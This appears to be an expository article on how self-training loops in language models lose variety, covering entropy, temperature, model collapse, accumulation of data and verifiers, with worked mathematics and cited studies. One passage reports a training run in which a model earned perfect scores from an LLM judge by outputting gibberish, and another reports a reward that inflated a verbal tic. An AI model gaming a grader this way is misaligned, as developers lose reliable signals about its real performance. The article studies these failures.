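# Entropy injection and off-distribution data as defences against degradation in self-improving AI loops

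## What self-improving loops are and how they can narrow

In a self-improving loop, an AI system produces some of the material used to train it. The system is usually a large language model, a program that predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from the text so far, and whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The model writes answers, problems or whole documents. Some process scores or sorts them, training adjusts the weights, and the updated model writes the next batch. Developers want such loops because expert-written data is expensive and because, as *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) argues, human feedback may teach little to a model that already matches its teachers. But a model that learns mostly from its own output can drift toward the same few answers or problems, while the scores its developers watch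 stay level or even rise.

"Self" in this literature does not mean "alone". Yang and colleagues require only that the loop run without continuous human supervision; teacher models, automatic checkers and other outside parts may all belong to it. A closed loop in the strict sense is much rarer: the model learns only from its own output, with no new data and no outside check. (Some authors use "closed" for any loop that no human reviews, which could include one full of fresh outside data.)

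### Five loops, step by step

In the simplest loop, a developer trains a model on human writing, has it generate a large body of new text, trains a successor on that text, and repeats the process with the successor. The procedure doesn't filter out bad text, and each successor's training data lacks anything its predecessor happened not to generate. Developers can also run this loop by accident when they train on web text that includes a lot of model output.

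Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In filtered fine-tuning, the model writes several worked answers to each problem, a check discards those that reach the wrong result, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rest. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) treat a method called STaR as a landmark of this family in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, their survey of 1,250 papers. The check protects accuracy but does little to preserve variety. If the model solves easy problems more often than hard ones, and mostly by one method, then easy problems solved by that method will fill the next training set.

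Reinforcement learning replaces the filter with a reward, a number that training is meant to increase. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, explained the procedure in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published in October 2025. A model might make a hundred attempts at a maths problem, of which three match the known answer. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns the model took before it recovered. Karpathy was criticising this indiscriminate credit, but the procedure also affects variety, because a method that appears in none of the hundred attempts gets no reinforcement, while methods that already work become more likely in the next round.

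Many tasks have no answer key, so developers sometimes use a second language model to grade the outputs. Karpathy described one such training run in which the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions started sensibly but then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Such text was not in the judge's training data, and the judge gave it full marks. Karpathy estimated that developers can train against this kind of judge for ten or twenty steps, but not for a hundred or a thousand.

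In self-play the model also supplies the questions. As proposer it sets a task, as solver it attempts the task, and the outcome provides the training signal. Chen and colleagues include a "zero-data" form that starts from a base model and no examples. Self-play can narrow if the solver settles on one way of answering or the proposer settles on one kind of task. In the second case, the solver's success rate can rise because the tasks have become so alike.

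The last loop changes an agent's harness and keeps the model's weights fixed. An agent is a language model that works in repeated steps with tools and memory, and Chen and colleagues use "harness" for everything around the model (instructions, tools, stored notes, saved skills). The agent attempts a task, writes down what seemed to work, reads those notes before the next task, and keeps revising them. Edits to the harness can last indefinitely, unlike a corrected answer, which is lost when the session ends. A note that recommends one approach steers later attempts toward it, and those attempts then produce notes mostly about that approach.

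Even when its weights are fixed, a model still tends to pull text toward its own habits. Chen and colleagues studied how models refine existing drafts of literary translations, across nine models and seven language pairs. Refinement mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. It moved the drafts toward the refining model's usual way of writing, and did much less to correct their errors.

### Entropy, temperature and off-distribution data

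To say how far a loop has narrowed, one needs a measure of spread. Entropy is the usual one. For a list of possible outputs with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and its unit is the bit. Suppose a model knows four jokes and tells each a quarter of the time. Its entropy is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits: two yes-or-no questions suffice to find out which joke is coming. Now suppose it tells one joke 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The favourite contributes about 0.04 bits and the other three about 0.20 between them, so the total is about 0.24. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of jokes, which has fallen from 4 to about 1.2. All four are still there, and someone who asked only once or twice would have no reason to suspect anything.

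The temperature setting changes the spread of outputs during sampling, without retraining. At temperature $T$, the sampler raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Temperatures below 1 make likely outputs even more likely, and temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. A language model applies temperature to each token, but treating each joke as a single choice simplifies the arithmetic. At a temperature of 2, the favourite joke falls from 97% to about 77%, each of the others rises to about 8%, and entropy rises back to about 1.15 bits.

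Changing the temperature cannot teach the model a fifth joke. Someone has to supply off-distribution data, meaning training examples that the current model, or its usual data source, would rarely produce. Whether an example is off-distribution depends on which model or source it is compared with, so a joke that is new to this model may be familiar at the comedy club where somebody recorded it. Off-distribution data is also not necessarily useful. A page of random letters is off-distribution, and so was "dhdhdhdh" for the judge that gave it full marks.

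### Karpathy's "silently collapsed" models

Karpathy said that people use a book as a set of prompts. They argue with it, discuss it with friends, and fit it to what they already know. He would like a stage of training in which a model does something similar. He sees a problem with having a model write reflections on a chapter and then training it on them, because each reflection looks fine by itself but ten of them turn out to be nearly the same. The samples are "silently collapsed", meaning that they cover a tiny part of the thoughts one might have about the chapter, and no single sample reveals this. A model that keeps training on too much of its own output gets worse. As an everyday example of narrow output, Karpathy said that ChatGPT seemed to know only about three jokes.

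Karpathy then extended the idea to people. He said children say startling things because they have not yet "overfit", while adults return to the same thoughts, learn more slowly and deteriorate. People therefore always have to seek entropy, he said, and conversation is a great source of it. Patel brought up the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's paper on the hypothesis that strange dreams keep the brain from overfitting to daily life. Karpathy called it an interesting idea, but said only that "maybe" the brain has some mechanism for adding entropy to what it generates for itself.

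People who repeat Karpathy's phrase about silent collapse tend to leave out his hedges. He said that there is possibly no fundamental solution, but when Patel returned to this about five minutes later, Karpathy answered that he did not know whether the problem is fundamental, or whether he had meant to say so. He guessed that training could probably keep entropy higher, but said he had not done the experiments. He expected control to be difficult, because a model pushed to vary its output may drift into very rare words or a language of its own. His remarks about people also seem inconsistent. He described humans as noisy but not collapsed, with a huge amount of entropy, shortly before he described adults as collapsed. Perhaps he meant that people narrow too, but less. He offered no measurement for either claim, and his remark about the three jokes reflects his impression of chatbots in 2025.

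Karpathy said that laboratories have had little reason to preserve diversity in their models' output, because most of what users want doesn't require it and varied output is harder to work with and to evaluate. That seems right for a single answer to a question about tax. It fails when the same model has to write ten thousand training examples, and Karpathy thought that laboratories were hurting themselves here. A model can therefore be narrow before any loop starts, and a loop that trains on its samples inherits the narrowness.

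### Overfitting, model collapse and diversity collapse

The conversation ran together three problems that can occur separately.

A model overfits when it captures the accidents of its training sample so closely that it does worse on new cases. A textbook example is a curve that passes exactly through ten noisy measurements but far from the eleventh. Overfitting can happen without a loop or machine-written data, since ten genuine measurements are enough. Karpathy mentioned that language models have a related ability to recite a random string after one or two passes over it, although the string contains no pattern worth learning. When Patel asked whether curbing such memorisation would also help against model collapse, Karpathy was unsure and called it almost "a separate axis". A few minutes earlier he had used "overfit" and "collapsed" as near synonyms.

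Model collapse requires a loop in which developers train successive generations of models on model output. The models first lose rare cases and then become less accurate. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who coined the term, trained a language model on its own text for nine generations. When they gave the last model a passage about church towers, it continued with a list of jackrabbits in different colours. One cause of collapse is sampling error, because a rare item missing from one generation's sample is hard to recover in the next.

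Diversity collapse is a narrowing of the range of a model's answers, or of the tasks it sets itself. The answers can still be good. The joke-teller at 0.24 bits has this problem even if the joke it tells most often is excellent. Benchmarks rarely catch diversity collapse because they usually measure whether an answer is right, not whether the model can give others. Training a model on its own output can cause it, as can a reward that favours one style.

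OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal tic through several generations of its models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. Staff later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited, the reward OpenAI had built to encourage that personality gave higher scores to answers with the creature words.

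OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop. Training rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so goblins became more common in the model's recorded attempts. The company reused model-written attempts as fine-tuning data, which made the next model even more likely to produce the word. Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instruction. GPT-5.5, which never shipped with that personality, used the words more than its predecessor, and a search of its fine-tuning data found many examples.

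This looks more like a mild relative of diversity collapse than the model collapse some commentators called it, since a reward started it and OpenAI reports no loss of accuracy or of rare knowledge. Even "diversity collapse" goes slightly beyond the evidence, because OpenAI counted words and did not measure the overall spread of answers. OpenAI also did not run a controlled test of how much the reused data contributed. It inferred that the tic had spread from one personality to the rest because two curves rose together. The tic was found and fixed by people outside the loop, not by a failing test. Users complained, a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for a check, and staff investigated. People then removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data.

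### What a loop can take from outside

"The loop needs something from outside" can mean at least four things, and the joke-teller is a convenient way to keep them apart.

Fresh real data consists of new examples from the world or from people, such as a comedy club recording that includes a fifth joke. It is the only one of the four that brings in facts the model did not have, and it can restore rare cases that earlier rounds lost.

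A verifier checks the model's attempts without relying on the model's own opinion. It can be a program that runs the code, a proof checker or an answer key. Its verdicts determine which candidates the loop keeps, but it adds no candidates of its own. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and if only three attempts in a hundred pass, the average is about 0.19 bits per attempt. Karpathy compared this to sucking supervision through a straw. Loops still do badly without a verifier. Chen and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues' finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Across the papers Chen and colleagues survey, stronger checks go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement, with formal proof as the strongest check and a model's opinion of itself as the weakest. This is a pattern in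 a young literature, 74% of it posted in 2026, and not the result of an experiment.

Random numbers can make a joke-telling model use its second or third choice of joke more often, or start from a word it would not have picked. This raises entropy without adding information about the world, so it can expose what the model already knows but rarely says. Randomness does not provide a way to separate good unusual outputs from bad ones.

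Designed scenarios are situations constructed to draw out unusual behaviour, such as telling a joke to a room of dentists or finishing a job after the database has vanished. Their new information comes from the design, so the loop gains something from outside if a person writes the scenarios or a program assembles them from real documents. If the model invents them unaided, the loop gains only what the model could already generate, and the scenarios may narrow along with everything else.

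Real systems mix these. Yang and colleagues list interaction with an environment as a separate source of training data, and a single tool call can serve more than one role. When an agent runs a program, the pass or fail is a verdict, while the contents of a web page it fetches may be fresh real data. This complicates many claims that a loop "works without external data", because a loop with no imported examples may still rely heavily on an imported check.

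### How closed the laboratories' loops are

In nearly all of the work that Chen and colleagues survey, a machine generates the improvement signal, while humans audit the results and decide what to deploy. The leading companies publish less, but the loops are also still open in the figures available. Anthropic began to report how much of its research AI performs in a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of that work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic did not find full autonomy in any of the areas it measured.

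In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, followed with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it internal data and interviews with staff. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

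These findings concern who does the research, not where the training data comes from. A laboratory could automate all its research and still train its models on fresh human writing, or it could use only human researchers and train largely on model output. Neither Anthropic's 26% nor McCandlish's summary gives the share of training text that models wrote. The goblin case is better evidence on that question, because a major laboratory fed its models' own answers back into training while people were still in charge.

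## Why a closed loop loses variety

In a closed loop, each new model learns only from the previous model's last batch of output. Variety can disappear by chance, because a finite batch misses some of what the model could have produced. It can also disappear because the sampling settings, training recipe or reward favour outputs that are already common. Chance losses take a long time to matter when batches are large, but larger batches don't prevent the bias towards common outputs, which can take effect within a few rounds.

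### Losing outcomes by chance

Suppose that each generation draws $N$ samples from the last one and learns their frequencies exactly. A convenient measure of diversity here is the chance that two independent draws differ:

$$V = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

A model that tells four jokes equally often has a $V$ of 0.75, while one that tells the same joke 97% of the time has a $V$ of about 0.06.

Now draw twice from the next generation. That generation reproduces the batch, so each draw amounts to picking one of the $N$ samples at random. With probability $1/N$, both draws pick the same sample and the results cannot differ. Otherwise they pick two separate samples, which the old model produced independently, and these differ with probability $V$. So, on average:

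$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) V_t$$

Population geneticists use essentially the same calculation for the loss of gene variants in small populations. Expected diversity halves in about 693 generations if $N$ is 1,000, and in about seven if $N$ is 10.

Rare outcomes can vanish much sooner. An outcome with probability 0.001 is missing from a batch of 1,000 with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. The next model then gives it a probability of zero, so no later batch can contain it. If the outcome does appear in the batch, it most often appears only once and has a similar chance of vanishing in the next generation.

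Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that, with a fixed batch size, the loop will with probability 1 reach a state where every sample in a batch is identical, after which no later batch can differ. The chance that a given sample is the one that remains equals its starting share, so a joke with a 1% share has a 1% chance of becoming the only joke left. Across a thousand such loops, that joke would still make up about 1% of all the jokes told, even though each loop had narrowed to a single joke.

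Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for a bell curve that each generation re-estimates from a fixed number of samples. Its variance shrinks to zero, even though the estimates are right on average, because the errors multiply across generations. For example, multiplying the variance by 1.5 in one generation and by 0.5 in the next leaves only 75% of it, although the two factors average 1.

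The fixed batch size matters. With batches that grow as 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on, expected diversity falls toward half its starting value and no further. Exact learning matters too, because a neural network gives at least a little probability to every token and generalises from similar examples, so a sentence missing from one batch may return later. For the same reasons, it can produce things that the original data never contained. Shumailov and colleagues therefore list both a network's limited ability to represent the data and imperfections in training as further sources of error.

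### Sharpening through temperature

Sampling at a temperature below 1 narrows the distribution even when the batch is infinitely large. Suppose that the new output replaces all the old data and that the next model learns its frequencies exactly. At temperature $T$, each round raises every probability to the power $1/T$, and the rescaling cancels in a ratio, so two outcomes with starting probabilities $p$ and $q$ have this ratio after $k$ rounds:

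$$\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{1/T^k}$$

Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 turns a 60/40 split between two outcomes into about 64/36 after one round and about 92/8 after five. After ten rounds, the outcome that began at 40% turns up less than once in a million draws. Each round starts from a distribution that earlier rounds have already sharpened, so five rounds at 0.7 have the same effect as one round at about 0.17.

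A low temperature makes the most common output even more common, but no temperature changes an exact tie. If a model told four jokes exactly 25% of the time each, those shares would stay the same indefinitely. In a real batch, one joke might make up 27% by chance, and a low temperature would then increase its lead in every later round.

Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect. They make all surviving outcomes equally likely, including nonsense, so they don't move the model back toward the original data. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) shows that a loop can still end in either state even when it keeps its old data and adds to it, unless enough outside data arrives each round. At exactly 1, the distribution in the paper's model may drift only a limited distance, though small training errors can still destabilise it.

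In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) found that a temperature of 1 did not prevent sharpening. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but the entropy of the model's answers fell by 60% over the first four rounds, from about 0.42 bits per token to 0.17. On the fifth of the test questions where the model was most confident, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80%.

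This sharpening is puzzling at first, because training on exact samples from a model's own distribution should not push it anywhere on average. The gradient gives the direction in which training moves the weights, and its expected value is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\nabla \log p(y)\right] = \sum_y p(y)\,\frac{\nabla p(y)}{p(y)} = \nabla \sum_y p(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Sumit and colleagues traced the sharpening to two ordinary choices that break the assumption. First, they sampled with "top-p" at 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 95%. Whenever one token alone reached 95%, the sampler picked it. This happened at 73% of steps at the start and 90% after five rounds, so the sampler excluded all alternatives more often as the model sharpened. Second, they trained on each answer twice. By the second pass, the model had already moved toward that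 answer, so the answer was no longer a fresh sample from the current model.

The repeated pass caused most of the sharpening. With neither a repeated pass nor top-p truncation, entropy stayed flat, at 0.42 bits in the first round and 0.43 four rounds later. Sumit and colleagues ran that version only once, but the result fits the mathematics. It also suggests that effects blamed on training on a model's own output may come from the particular recipe.

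### Sharpening through a reward

A filter or reward also changes the distribution. If a fraction $w(x)$ of the outputs of type $x$ pass, then $x$ makes up this share of the next training set:

$$p'(x) = \frac{w(x)\,p(x)}{\sum_y w(y)\,p(y)}$$

The formula applies to any gate that accepts some outputs more often than others. Suppose a model solves geometry problems by algebra half the time and by drawing a diagram the other half. Algebra gives the right answer in 90% of attempts and diagrams in 60%. Keeping only correct solutions multiplies the odds of algebra by 1.5 each round. If the next model copies the surviving mix, algebra's share rises to 60% after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten.

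Over the first five rounds the model's pass rate rises from 75% to about 87%, while the entropy of its choice of method falls from 1 bit to about 0.52. A benchmark that records only correct answers would show the steady improvement but not the loss of variety, which matters when the model meets a problem that needs a diagram.

Unlike temperature, which favours common outputs, a reward favours outputs that score well, so it can promote a rare method that works, but only if that method appears in the batch. A filter that passed both methods equally often would not change the 50/50 split.

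Selecting outputs by reward is identical to lowering the sampling temperature if the reward is the model's own confidence. When each output is kept with probability proportional to $p(x)^c$, the surviving outputs follow $p(x)^{1+c}$, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of $1/(1+c)$. If $c$ is 3/7, that temperature is 0.7. Sumit and colleagues tried a cruder version, keeping the half of each round's answers that the model was most confident in. This made overconfidence worse, although they ran this version only once too.

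### The OPT-125M experiment

The experiment that made model collapse famous involved both chance and sharpening. Shumailov and colleagues released it in 2023 as a preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, and *Nature* published a revised version in 2024. They used Meta's OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

They fine-tuned OPT-125M on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next generation trained on that dataset, and the cycle repeated. Because the prompts came from the original articles, real text still influenced every generation, so even this loop was not completely closed.

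The team generated the continuations with beam search, which tracks several likely continuations (five here) and looks for the most probable one. This is closer to sampling at a low temperature than to drawing fairly from the model's distribution. The experiment therefore cannot separate the damage caused by finite sampling from the damage caused by always looking for likely text.

The team measured performance by perplexity on real WikiText-2 text. Perplexity is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, according to the model, so lower is better. It was 115 before any fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. Later generations, trained only on model output for five passes over the data, lost some performance, which the paper gives as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This could mean a rise of 20 to 28 points or a rise from 20 to 28, but the second reading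 is hard to reconcile with a starting point of 34.

In another setting, Shumailov and colleagues also trained each generation on a random 10% of the original data and reported only minor degradation. This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the original data, because these models also trained for ten passes instead of five.

With each generation, the models produced more text to which the original model assigned a high probability, which is the expected narrowing. But a growing minority of their output was text that the original model would almost never have produced. The church-tower prompt led to a long list of languages by the fifth generation and to jackrabbits at the ninth. The team tried penalising repeated phrases, but this made later models worse, doubling their perplexity compared with the original experiment.

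Shumailov and colleagues wrote that they could easily repeat the work with larger models and without fine-tuning, but did not, citing the environmental impact of training. None of their language-model runs accumulated real and generated data together or used a verifier to remove bad text. Their conclusion is about "indiscriminate" use of model output, though popular accounts often omit that qualification. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have since argued that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training.

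### How fast the loss is in practice

Chance should reduce variety only slowly when batches contain thousands of texts, yet some experiments have found repetitive output within a few generations. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found an unexpected cause of this repetition in their own loops. In each generation, they had small open models continue 4,200 Wikipedia passages, kept 2,100 of the texts, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. In one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of unique four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 after three generations.

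The cause was a shared random seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. The vLLM software gave every text in the batch the same seed and therefore the same random draws. A token favoured by the draw at the tenth step could be chosen at that step in hundreds of unrelated texts. Training made that token more likely, and the next generation reused the seed, so the same draw favoured it again.

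The unique share ended at about 0.95 when Liu and Han changed the shared seed each generation, and stayed above 0.99 when they gave each text its own seed. They also examined data released with a peer-reviewed study of model collapse and found nearly as much copying as a shared seed would produce. Some published rates of collapse may therefore be due more to a software setting than to recursive training. But a shared seed cannot explain the OPT-125M result, because that experiment used beam search, which does not use random draws.

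Removing the fault did not make the loops safe. Of the eight models tested without it, five drifted slowly, as the theory of finite sampling suggests, but three became incoherent within three generations. The word sequences of those three remained varied, so a measure of variety can stay high even when the text is incoherent.

### Why self-imitation has no direction

Sampling error and low temperatures both change a model whether or not the change improves it. Hector Zenil built a broader argument on this in January 2026. *Hackaday*, a technology site, covered it under the title *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning*, and summarised it as saying that a statistical model cannot improve itself without continuous outside input. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) is the current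 version. It states that it corrects two claims that were too strong, and describes its thesis as "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem".

The core of the argument takes one line. Let $Q$ be the old model's distribution, and let $R$ be the distribution of a successor trained to predict samples from $Q$. With unlimited samples, the successor's average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[-\log R(x)\right] = H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, R)$$

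The first term, $H(Q)$, is the old model's entropy, which the successor cannot change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $R$ is from $Q$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. An exact copy of the old model therefore minimises the objective. A successor may differ because of a small batch or a low temperature, but nothing in the objective makes the difference an improvement.

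A reward or verifier gives the loop a direction. Zenil and colleagues accept this, and insist only that a description of the system should then include the reward or verifier. A chess program can generate all its own games, but the rules decide who won. A proof checker can reject a proof to which the model assigns high confidence. Such loops can run without human writing or labour and still be open in Zenil and colleagues' sense, because something other than the model can show that its output is wrong.

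One withdrawn claim was that the share of outside data must never approach zero. In fact, the amount needed depends on how the corrections add up over time. The other claim concerned methods that search for short programs to explain data. The current paper still favours these methods, but accepts that they are subject to the limits that information theory places on all processing.

*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* presents a model in which successive learners trained on generated data can settle on a stable, structured dataset instead of degrading. This happens because deep networks favour some kinds of structure over others as they learn, so the changes they introduce when copying data are not always random damage. The result is for simplified, linear networks, and a structured dataset may still be inaccurate or lack variety.

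### Why "no new information" does not mean "no improvement"

The limits that Zenil and colleagues accept include the data processing inequality. Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, is the number of bits by which learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

The proof is short. There are two ways to split what $Y$ and $Z$ together reveal about $X$, and the totals must agree:

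$$I(X;Z) + I(X;Y \mid Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z \mid Y)$$

The last term is zero because, once $Y$ is known, $Z$ provides no further information about $X$. The term $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ cannot be negative, so $I(X;Z)$ cannot exceed $I(X;Y)$.

In a closed loop, $X$ is the world, $Y$ is one model and $Z$ is the next model, trained only on $Y$'s output. Each generation can lose information about the world but cannot gain any. Random numbers do not help, because they are unrelated to the world. The joke-teller might by luck produce the fifth joke from the comedy club word for word, but nothing inside the loop would distinguish it from a joke that nobody has ever told. If developers keep the original training text, a later model can relearn what an earlier one lost, up to the limit of the information in that text.

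The inequality does not rule out improvement in a closed loop, because it counts information as present even if nobody could extract it in a lifetime. The number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, yet most people need some time to find them. Zenil and colleagues make the same point with a list of positions, one of which is marked. With 1,024 positions, the complete list contains 10 bits about where the mark is. A learner that can inspect only half the positions gains 5.5 bits on average. With more computing time, it can inspect more positions and gain more information from the same list.

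Sharpening can also turn knowledge a model already has into better answers. Suppose the 60/40 split is between the right and wrong answers to a sum, with the right answer at 60%. Five rounds at a temperature of 0.7 raise accuracy from 60% to 92% without adding any new facts. If the wrong answer is at 60% instead, the same five rounds cut accuracy from 40% to 8%. Sharpening therefore helps only when the model's most likely answer is right, and the loop cannot determine that from the answer's probability. For a request with many good answers, such as a request for a joke, sharpening removes variety in either case.

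Search combined with verification is more dependable. The rules of chess already determine the best moves, so a program that improves by playing against itself learns only what the rules imply, yet it can still go from losing to winning. The system needs the rules from the start but doesn't need new ones added later.

Zenil and colleagues tested the value of search on short binary sequences generated by simple rules. Each method was given 16 bits and had to predict the next 64. A small neural network trained on those 16 bits got 54.4% right, barely better than guessing. A method that searched a list of candidate rules and averaged the predictions of those that fitted the 16 bits got 74.8%, and its accuracy rose as it searched more rules on the same data. The test favoured search, because the researchers supplied a family of rules that included the right one. Giving shorter rules more weight,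 which the paper recommends as a principle, got 65.4% in this test, worse than the plain average.

They also compared loops that gained one more bit of evidence in each of 14 cycles. When the loop supplied its own bits, final accuracy was 53.8%, about where it had started. When the researchers supplied true bits at random positions, accuracy reached 99%. When the loop could choose the positions, accuracy reached 100% and the loop found the rule sooner. In all three versions the current hypothesis agreed perfectly with the evidence the loop had accepted, so this agreement could not show which loops were learning.

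The researchers call the source of the true bits a verifier, but it also supplied fresh real data. A bit has only two possible values, so learning whether a guess is right reveals the answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that outside information helps, but weaker evidence about a checker that can only reject a long proof or a failed program.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that when a language model repeatedly revises its own text without such help, it typically stops improving after a few rounds. They treat this as a separate obstacle from model collapse, since a system could judge itself perfectly and still train on data that had lost its rare cases. In the geometry example, a perfect answer key would not bring back the diagrams that had disappeared from the batch.

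## How much fresh outside data a loop needs

The amount of fresh outside data a loop needs depends partly on whether the developer keeps the old data. Each round, the developer can replace the training set with the newest model's output or add that output to the existing set. In either case, the developer can also add fresh real data.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacement with accumulation in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. The first model fits a batch of noisy measurements and then labels the same inputs. The researchers add new noise to those labels, and the next model fits these noisy labels.

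Let $w_n$ be the weights of the $n$th model, and let $e_n$ be the error that the noise in the $n$th batch would cause in a fit to that batch alone. Under replacement, each model copies its predecessor and adds a new error:

$$w_n = w_{n-1} + e_n$$

The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up, and the $n$th model's expected squared error is $n$ times that of the first.

Under accumulation, the $n$th model averages the fits to all $n$ batches. The first $n-1$ batches together give $w_{n-1}$, because the previous model trained on exactly those. The newest batch gives $w_{n-1} + e_n$, but it counts for only one part in $n$:

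$$w_n = \frac{n-1}{n}\,w_{n-1} + \frac{1}{n}\left(w_{n-1} + e_n\right) = w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

Squaring divides each new contribution by $n^2$. The total, as a multiple of the first model's error, is therefore

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

However long the loop runs, its expected squared error stays within 64% of its starting value, even though the original data makes up only 1% of the training set by the hundredth generation.

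Accumulation also makes the training set larger, which might explain the benefit. To check, Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed a loop that discards its old data but generates $n$ times as much new data for the $n$th model. The error then grows as $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, much more slowly than under replacement but without an upper limit.

The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's. The three rows with fresh real data extend the same calculation, assuming each batch is much larger than the number of weights.

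| Training data for the $n$th model | $n = 10$ | $n = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic batch only | 10 | 100 |
| Newest synthetic batch only, $n$ times as large | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| Original data and every synthetic batch | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| Same, but 10% of each new batch is real | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| Same, but 50% of each new batch is real | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Real data only, one new batch per round | 0.10 | 0.01 |

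With 10% fresh real data, the loop gets about 19% worse by the fourth generation before it starts to improve. After a hundred generations, it has removed only about a fifth of the first model's error. By then the developer has collected nearly eleven batches' worth of real data, and training on that data alone would have removed about 90% of the error. Synthetic data never helps in this regression, and a developer who could identify it would do better to discard it. The benefits of real loops must come from something the regression leaves out, such as a verifier.

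Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each generation was trained from scratch and wrote as many new stories as the original collection held. Error on held-out stories rose in every configuration when the new stories replaced the old, and stayed level or fell when both were kept. By the eighth generation of replacement, a 125-million-weight model was writing nonsense phrases such as "Grandma's possibilitant". The runs that kept both also trained for more steps, because their datasets grew, but a control with equally large datasets and none of the original stories still got worse.

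A model that generates the shapes of drug molecules gave similar results over eight generations. For a model that generates faces, accumulation slowed the decline without stopping it. The model still produced faces of different genders, but no longer seemed to produce faces with glasses or accessories. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention that Gonzalo Martínez and colleagues saw rapid deterioration despite accumulation, with a different kind of model and a much smaller dataset. Accumulation can also fail when the model samples at a low temperature. Keeping old data takes few resources and usually helps, but it doesn't guarantee that rare cases survive.

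### Opposite verdicts on the same kind of loop

Linear regression also led Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, to a much gloomier conclusion, which is that a training set with as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. They assume that a fixed share $p$ of the data is synthetic while the whole training set grows without limit. The synthetic labels follow weights that differ from the true ones by $\delta$. With enough data the noise averages out, and the fitted weights settle at a compromise, $w^* + p\delta$, where $w^*$ stands for the true weights. If the inputs are on a common scale, the squared error cannot fall below about

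$$p^2\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

With 1% synthetic data, this floor is one ten-thousandth of the synthetic source's own squared error. With 50%, it is a quarter.

Whether the floor matters depends on how much data there is. Suppose a model has 100 weights, the noise has a variance of 1, and $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ is also 1. The ordinary error from $N$ examples is then about $100/N$. It falls to the floor after 400 examples if half the data is synthetic, after 10,000 if a tenth is, and after a million if 1% is. At 1%, the floor would be negligible for a small project, but a very large one could gain almost nothing from most of its data.

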